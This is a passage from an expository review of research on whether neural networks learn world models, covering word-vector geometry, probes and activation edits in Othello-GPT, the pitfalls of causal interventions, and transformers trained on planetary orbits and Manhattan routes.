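The proofs cover only word vectors, and they assume that M has no negative eigenvalues. In the Wikipedia data about half are negative, so the theory tends to get the overall size of the waves wrong, though it gets their frequencies and relative sizes right. Similar shapes have been observed in language models, but not proved to arise there, and these models also do things that the theory leaves out. For example, "May" sits off the circle of months in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades from layer to layer once the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

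### Erasing the months' own counts

To test whether the circle came only from how often months occur with each other, Karkada and colleagues removed those counts. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they changed the matrix rather than the text. They set P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which made all 144 entries 0. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for the 25,000 words. The months still lay on a circle in the correct order, and their dot products were close to the erased co-occurrence values.

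This happens because the calendar affects many other words too. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". The circle reappeared when the researchers used a matrix of only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again erasing the entries between months. It did not reappear when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

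Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences the observed ones. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a favourite time t_i, and its probability rises and falls around that time:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

The function g peaks at 0 and averages to zero over the year. Suppose that t is the only thing connecting two words. Averaging over the year then gives

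P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. So the distance rule, which the earlier argument had to assume, follows from the model. The test's outcome follows too. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while erasing the months' own entries does a fixed amount of damage. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors hardly move.

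This also explains an apparent conflict with Avery and colleagues, who concluded that the standard methods need nearby cities to occur together more often. Their artificial texts contained only city names and a few words for relations, so no other words could make up for the missing frequencies as "ski" did. Real text about places has many such words because, as Barenholtz points out, places in the same region tend to share vocabulary for language, culture and weather. However, Karkada and colleagues ran the deletion test only on months, and merely suggest that the same argument applies to geography.

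### A planet seen from the side

Text isn't the only kind of data that contains the state of the system behind it. Suppose that a planet moves around a circle by 30° a day and we see its orbit edge-on, so that our only daily reading is how far it is to one side, cos θ. A reading of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the planet could be at 60° or at 300°. If the next day's reading is 0, it was at 60°, and if the next reading is 0.87, it was at 300°. The coordinate we can't see is in fact a weighted sum of the two readings:

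sin θ = 1.73 × (today's reading) − 2 × (tomorrow's reading)

Floris Takens generalised this in a theorem published in 1981. It applies to a smooth, deterministic system whose state takes n numbers to describe, when a single quantity is recorded at regular intervals. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings determines the state. The windows form a copy of the space of states, which may be bent and stretched but merges no two states.

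Li and colleagues therefore warn that someone might train a network to predict the next reading, find the full state in its activations, and mistake this for impressive learning, when the state was already in the input. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input. By that criterion, finding the planet's position with a linear probe is no evidence of learning, since a linear probe on two raw readings would find it too. In a more complicated system, the copy of the state in the readings may be so distorted that a linear probe on them fails, and a network that undoes the distortion has learned something substantial.

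The comparison with text is imperfect, because Takens's theorem requires a deterministic system and exact readings. Also, every window that the network receives contains the planet's position, whereas the word "Lyon" doesn't contain the names of Lyon's neighbours. The associations between Lyon and its neighbours are scattered across the training text, so a language model that receives only the name must have stored some information about them in its parameters.

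### Text alone, or geography by way of text

On one reading of these results, the geometry comes from text statistics alone. The derivation uses only the matrix M, so any text with the same counts would give the same vectors, whether or not the places exist. Avery and colleagues mapped cities that don't exist, and they recount earlier work in which latent semantic analysis closely reproduced a map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. Where the text differs from the world, the vectors follow the text. The curve of years that Karkada and colleagues computed has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them, although those years lasted no longer than others. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, conclude that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation.

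On the other reading, geography shapes the network through text. The counts presumably depend on distance because neighbouring towns share roads, weather and employers, and people write about these things. The latent variable in the seasonal model also has a counterpart outside the text, since snow falls in some months and not in others. If Lyon had stood on the Atlantic coast, people would have written about it differently, and a network trained on their writing would have had different activations. Karkada and colleagues lean toward this reading when they write that models trained only on text develop "a form of perceptual grounding".

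Both readings are compatible with every count and every probe score, because geography may cause the statistics that in turn cause the activations. They differ over what the activations are about, which depends partly on whether a causal route through other people's writing is enough for reference. Middle-earth shows why the existence of such a route doesn't settle what the activations are about. Tolkien drew maps of it and kept his story consistent with them, so maps outside the text shaped its statistics, even though the place they depict doesn't exist.

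## Does changing the activation change behaviour in the way the content predicts?

We have to intervene on a network's activations to tell whether it uses the map that a probe finds in it, because word counts and probe scores can't show this. With cities, it is hard to say exactly how a language model's next word should change if we moved Lyon to Finland on that map. The board game Othello is a better test case because its rules determine the legal moves for every arrangement of discs.

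### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the colour on a square may change many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, and the task was to predict the next one. The researchers supplied no rules and no board. The network's 60 tokens, one for each playable square, started with random vectors, so it could learn that B4 and C4 are neighbours only from the games.

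After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. Memorizing whole games doesn't explain this, because a second network, trained only on games that didn't open with C5, had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

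| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network did better than that, since even random layers preserve some of their input. Training the network barely reduced the linear probe's error, but it reduced the error of the nonlinear probe, which has one hidden layer, to 1.7%. The nonlinear probe performed poorly on the untrained network, which suggests that it wasn't computing the board state by itself.

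To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations. Let x be an activation, p(x) the probe's prediction from it, and B′ a board that differs from the real one in a single disc. The loss L measures how far the prediction is from B′. They repeatedly applied

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where α sets the size of each step. Training a network works in much the same way, except that here the activation changes while the network's settings stay fixed. A single edit didn't last. When they flipped a disc at one layer, the next layer flipped it back, presumably because it also drew on unedited information from earlier layers and moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

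Suppose, for example, that Black opens at C5. Black then has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has one on E4, and White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. Now suppose the edit is meant to flip E5 to white. On the edited board, E6 is illegal because it no longer traps anything, and B5 and C3 are legal because each traps black discs against E5. If the edit works, the network's four most likely moves should be B5, C3, C4 and C6. If it has no effect, E6 will still be among the four and at least one of the new moves will be missing, which makes at least two errors.

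Li and colleagues counted errors in this way on 1,000 boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per board on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same altered boards.

The unreachable boards are the stronger test. The board in the example is unreachable because after a single move there are always four black discs and one white. If the network did not represent the board and had only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences, an edit towards a reachable board might still succeed by turning the activation into one that belongs to a different game, with continuations the network had learned. But no game leads to an unreachable board, so the network would have no learned continuations for it and could hardly get the legal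 moves right unless its computation depended on the individual discs.

The effects were also specific. Li and colleagues flipped discs one at a time and recorded how the probability of the network's preferred move changed. That probability depended almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, where people choose moves to win, many other discs mattered too.

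### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code in the same network. When they labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with at most about 75% when they used "black" and "white".

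A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is then

c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce this product, because the weight on m would have to be positive on Black's turns and negative on White's. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe can multiply, so it could convert ownership into colour. Ownership is also more convenient for the task, because the rules are the same for both players.

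With the linear code, an edit is a single addition at each layer, x′ = x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping discs this way left an average of 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02.

The older edit, which specified colours, scored 0.12 on the same test. On any given turn, making a disc black also makes it the current player's or the opponent's, so a successful edit doesn't show whether the activation represents colour or ownership. The argument for ownership is based on the simplicity of the encoding and on the network's attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

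### Layers where edits fail

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. In the middle layers of an eight-layer network, the edit made the predictions resemble those for the substituted board. In the last two layers it had no apparent effect, although probes there read the board with about 99.5% accuracy. These results help to answer a worry about the earlier experiments, where the edits continued up to the output and so might have changed the moves directly, without any further computation on the board.

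Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with only one layer. These played legal moves at least about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the state of roughly 90% of the squares from their activations. But editing the represented board didn't change the moves as predicted, so the experiment gave no evidence that these networks used the representation. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer did use its representation of the board.

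Even the eight-layer network doesn't seem to rely on its representation of the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board first becomes decodable. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may often be enough. Yet edits to the board representation in 1,000 endgames left only 0.112 errors per board, which suggests that the network uses both.

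### Many local rules

The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network computes the board from a list of moves. It concluded that the network probably applies many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, though a single compact procedure might exist alongside them. For example, one neuron activates when the opponent has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is crude because it doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so other neurons presumably have to correct it.

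Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree that reaches each prediction through at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the rules describe patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

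They then chose two patterns for each playable square, either of which would make a move there legal, and set to zero the neurons whose trees matched one of them. If the trees are right, this should lower the move's probability when it is legal through the matched pattern but not when it is legal through the other. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the matched pattern and in 8% of positions with the other. The neurons evidently do much of what the trees describe, but the move remained fairly likely in most positions, so something else must also support it.

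Local rules are compatible with the network representing the board, because the rules that pick out legal moves take the state of particular squares as their input. The edits' error of 0.06 on unreachable boards is good evidence that the network uses the state of individual squares to determine which moves are legal. It is much weaker evidence that the network has learned one general rule about trapping discs, because a large enough collection of local rules would pass the same test. If a "world model" must include the laws of the world as well as its current state, these experiments don't show whether Othello-GPT has one.

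*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. So the ability to play legally doesn't depend on one small network's design.

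Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps between the activations of different models and found them highly similar, with average cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.97. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies offered. That is hard to accept, because they edited no activations, and two networks can resemble each other without either encoding a board. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, a stage at which models trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time.

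### Moving a city

The evidence from edits is much less clear in language models. *More than Correlation* applied the gradient method to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. It prompted the model with a city and its region, followed by "is located in the country of", and used a location probe to edit the city's activation at the twelfth layer. Moving the activation closer to the true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by 49.6 points.

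They explain the lopsided result by saying that the model was already doing about as well as it could. That may be right, but general damage to the activation would also explain it. Moving the activation eighty steps away from the right answer, with no particular target, could leave it useless for any purpose. Random changes had little effect in a related test, so the direction of the edit matters, but that doesn't show whether the direction represents location.

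An edit is more informative if it moves the activation towards a specific value. The researchers shifted GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, then applied a classifier they had trained to identify a city's country from the last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. In Othello, by contrast, the edited network got nearly all the altered moves right. The country test is also ambiguous, since an edit that affected only a country label would shift the scores in the same way. Testing distances between cities would better distinguish a change in location from a change in country label.

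An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested positions that the model must work out from the prompt. In one task, a point starts at the origin and goes through a series of moves, rotations and reflections, and the model chooses the point's final position from a list. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was right 62% of the time in English. Probes recovered the position only moderately well, with a best R² of 0.40 in English.

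An and colleagues then patched the model, replacing its activations partway through with those for a different position. They report that the answers shifted towards that position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers, much as in Othello-GPT. But the accompanying chart shows how far the model's activations moved, not how often its answers changed.

They also deleted features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Deleting the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on the position task and by 29% on a task about which way someone faces after a series of turns. Deleting non-spatial features made a negligible difference.

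The 29% drop must be relative, because the model answered at most 28% of the facing questions correctly in any language. From a baseline of 28%, that is about 16 fewer right answers out of 200, on a task where An and colleagues describe performance as near chance. Their probes also found almost no trace of the facing direction, with an R² of about zero. The deleted features evidently affected the answers, but it is doubtful that they represented the direction faced. The position task is better evidence, because the model has some ability at it, the position is partly decodable, and patching reportedly changes the answers as predicted.

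### Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

An edit can produce exactly the predicted output and still mislead us about how the network normally works. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily edits create activations that no real input would produce. Suppose that a network's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with one activation at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). A researcher who combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gets (r, r), which is well outside the disc because it is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre.

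Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an activation outside the natural set, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also examined three common kinds of edit in real models, and in each case the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

This may be harmless. If the next step of the computation multiplies the activation by a matrix W, then any change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. The danger is that a change will activate a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units, which receive an activation with four entries. Each unit computes a sum and outputs it if it is positive, and otherwise outputs 0:

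- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "A" if any output is above 0 and "B" otherwise. A researcher takes the average natural activation for A, subtracts the average for B, and gets (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to each natural B activation should turn it into an A activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
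|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the predicted answer, but one of them works entirely through unit 3, which outputs 0 for every natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that both edits show how the network normally tells A from B.

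Edits can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with another layer, a third possible answer, "C", and a number that depends on the context. The edit that activates unit 3 gives the answer "A" when that number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without an edit, the answer is never "C" when the number is below 1. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would conclude that the edit worked and miss this effect.

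An edit that creates an unreachable Othello board, one that no game produces, probably takes the activation outside its natural range. Some of the computation could then run through units that are inactive in real games. Such a silent pathway is unlikely to account for the whole result, because it would have to yield the right legal moves on nearly all of 1,000 boards. For reachable boards, a researcher can check for this pathway by comparing the edited activation with one from a real game that arrives at the same board. A silent pathway is a more serious concern for the cities that *More than Correlation* pushed away from their true coordinates, because it would only have to reduce accuracy.

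### Keeping edits realistic

Grant and colleagues propose making closeness to natural activations part of the method. They use *interchange interventions*, which replace part of one activation with the corresponding part of another. To decide which part to replace, they learn an *alignment map*, which rewrites an activation so that certain entries correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Their maps are linear, whereas a sufficiently flexible map could, under some assumptions, match any network to any algorithm.

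Call the map A, and let D be a matrix that keeps the entries for one variable and sets the rest to zero. With I as the identity matrix, the edited activation is

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)A(h_target) + D·A(h_source))

Normally, researchers choose A so that the network's output after the edit matches what the algorithm predicts. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural results. They average natural activations whose variables already have the values that the edit should produce, call the average h_CL, and compute

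L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The penalty is small when the edited activation is close to the average and points in the same direction. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, giving the penalty a small weight brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful. In a small artificial network, training the map on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between the distributions of edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of edits still worked. The resulting maps also transferred better to inputs unlike those used to fit them.

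However, an edited activation that is close to natural ones can still activate pathways that are normally silent, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. They recommend that researchers report how far their edits depart from natural activations and test each edit in varied contexts.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, could compare each edited activation with a natural one. Their network predicts the motion of two colliding objects and carries a list of 192 numbers from one moment to the next. They trained it on ordinary trajectories and on trajectories in which one object's velocity suddenly changes, so they could show it a changed velocity, check that it continued the motion correctly, and record the activation it produced.

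They extracted four directions from the differences between changed and unchanged activations in the training data, and fitted a formula for how far to move along each one to produce a desired change in velocity. In the test, they edited the activation once and let the network run for twelve steps with no further input or correction. The predicted motion followed the intended path, and the edit outperformed controls such as random changes and edits aimed at the wrong target. The procedure also met their preregistered standard for replication, which was success in at least two of three newly trained networks.

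This is a more demanding test than the Othello experiments in one respect, because Li and colleagues had to repeat their edit at successive layers to stop the network from reversing it. But when Liu and Chen tried to change an object's position instead of its velocity, the edits failed the controls for specificity. Their evidence that an edit can set the state of the simulated world is therefore limited to velocity.

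## Does the network apply the same world state to new tasks?

Edits to Othello-GPT's activations show that the network uses the state of the board to choose legal moves, the one task it learned in training. Someone who knows where the discs are can also use that knowledge for other tasks, such as working out who has more discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks can do the same. When a network learns a new task from very few examples, its predictions for other inputs indicate which inputs it treats as alike. The test is called an inductive bias probe, because an *inductive bias* is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Unlike a linear probe, it uses the network's predictions rather than its activations.

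### Labels that depend only on the state

The researcher chooses a set of world states and a function φ that gives the state φ(x) for each input x. Each state gets a random label, 0 or 1, so inputs with the same state share a label. The researcher then *fine-tunes* the network, which means training it a little further, on 100 labelled examples and records its predictions for other inputs. Vafa and colleagues did this with 100 datasets, starting each time from the same trained network.

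Let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and let 1(a, b) be 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

where E is an average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the network gives the same answer to inputs with the same state (it "respects" state). D-IB measures how often it gives different answers to inputs with different states (it "distinguishes" state).

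For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3. We fine-tune a network on the labels of the shortest and longest of these sequences, then have it predict all four. If the network ignores position and only registers whether a sequence has more than one move, it will make these predictions:

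| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | right | stay, right | right, right | right, stay, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sequences that lead to position 2 get the same prediction in two of the four rows, and those that lead to position 3 get the same prediction in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. Of the 16 comparisons between sequences that lead to different positions, 12 agree, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that tracked position would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since random labels for two positions match half the time. A network that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get.

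### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

They applied the test to networks trained on walks along a line of up to five positions, and to networks trained on Othello games. The table gives results for a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. "Random start" means the network had no training before the fine-tuning.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
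|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks almost always made legal moves. But on Othello, the trained transformer was no better than the untrained one at treating move sequences alike when they led to the same board, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. These scores cover a narrow range of boards, because all the Othello inputs came from 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves. Vafa and colleagues used a single set of moves so that a network couldn't score well just by checking which squares the players had used.

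The networks seem instead to group inputs by their legal next moves. On a line of five positions, the three in the middle all allow a step either way, so a network can predict legal moves without telling them apart. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.46 for the first kind of pair and 0.63 for the second. All five network designs scored lower on the first kind, both on the line and in Othello. A network that treated all boards with the same legal moves as identical would score about 0 on those pairs, so 0.46 indicates only a tendency to group them.

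The same study contains evidence that training on Othello does help with new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to predict three facts about the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. The transformer already trained on Othello got 96%, 97% and 99.6% right, compared with 75%, 86% and 97% for one that started from random weights. Prior training improved accuracy on all three tasks for all five network designs.

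Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on these tasks and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with better inductive bias transfer better. But they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculating them from the published tables gives values of nearly the same size, but negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. This result depends heavily on one untrained network, which transferred poorly and had a very high ratio because it gave different answers to almost every input. These correlations don't support using the probe's scores to predict transfer.

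### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits would learn the force that explains them. Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences, each recording the positions of up to ten planets around a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its one-step-ahead predictions had about 6,000 times less squared error than assuming that each planet stays where it is.

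In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between planet and sun. To find out what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple predictor that received the true state instead of the orbit recovered Newton's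 law from all five samples.

Missing information about mass can't explain the failure. A planet's mass can't be determined from its orbit around a much heavier sun, but Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, and only the distance varies within a system. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no simple law, since a formula search on scattered predictions will probably return a different formula each time.

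The researchers also gave three commercial models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit with ten of its 450 force values filled in, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the rest were poor. The test was small, and newer models have since overtaken these three.

### Kepler's solution and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Every token starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from the orbits which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained network's token vectors, R² was only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters.

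Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't work out a force that depends on distance from such a poor map. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the probe tested only the vectors at the network's input, and a network that predicts positions almost perfectly must hold finer information somewhere. They accept that this information might be stored in a form that a linear probe misses.

To see what determines the quality of the map, they trained small networks on sine waves and found that the unexplained share of the variance roughly followed

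1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and undoing that takes about 2.2 times as much data.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, since nearby positions then have similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that the network uses each predicted position to predict the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With this change, networks given continuous coordinates did better than those given tokens at every amount of data tested.

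But a network that could see 100 past positions still didn't arrive at Newton's solution. There are two ways to continue an orbit. Kepler's is to fit an ellipse to all the past positions and follow the curve. Newton's needs only the last two positions, because for a short time step Δt

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a(r_t) · Δt²

Here r_t is the position at step t, and a is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another network that received only two positions as input.

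To tell the solutions apart, they fitted linear probes at every layer and took the best score for each quantity. The targets for Newton's solution were the size and components of the force. The targets for Kepler's were the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and a vector that gives the ellipse's orientation and how elongated it is.

| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
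|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. Networks given more positions also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the goal of accurate prediction does not by itself favor Newton's solution.

The probes establish less than the labels "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" suggest. In these simulations the sun's pull was the same for every orbit, so a planet's position and velocity at one moment determine both the force and the whole ellipse. Each network therefore has the information for both descriptions, and the scores show only which one a weighted sum can extract more precisely. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations to check which quantities the network uses, and they didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. Their result shows that transformers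 can be made to encode force very precisely, but not that they would apply it to a new task. It also doesn't contradict the earlier finding, since Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the question was whether models had made the leap so far, not whether they could.

### Getting lost in Manhattan

A similar disagreement had already arisen over street navigation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and turns such as "N" or "SW". The next turn that the networks rated most likely was nearly always legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

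Predicting legal next moves can be weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows. Columns rarely fill up, so a player who ignores the board and picks columns at random would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore tested longer continuations, using routes through streets. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The *compression* test generates 30 continuations of one route, and the network fails if it gives any turn in them a probability of 1% or less after the other route. The *distinction* test checks whether the network allows different continuations after routes to different places.

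On compression, where a perfect score is 1, a network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid, but only 6% were valid when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn the network rated least likely. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. By contrast, an Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression.

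Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also changed the taxi's position in the activations to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then output the correct turn from the new position, compared with 0% without the edit.

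Beckmann and colleagues attribute the compression failures to errors in how the network tracks the taxi's location. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, both routes led to activations that identified the correct intersection. The errors came later, mostly when the taxi had made many turns and was still far from its destination, which is rare in the training data. In those situations, the signal for the current intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal throughout raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, which supports their explanation but leaves much of the shortfall unexplained.

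The original verdict is better supported for the network trained on shortest paths, where only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard of decodability. A better map also doesn't guarantee a much better compression score. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a training method in which the network also learns to predict its own next activation. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks, a probe could recover 95% of street connections with this method and 82% without it, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56.

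Their analysis also bears on the Othello result. In the random-walk network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations, yet a probe can still tell them apart. A network can therefore group states by legal moves without losing the distinctions within each group. The grouping can even help, because if the network confuses two intersections in the same group, its next turn is still legal.

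### What a failure to transfer shows

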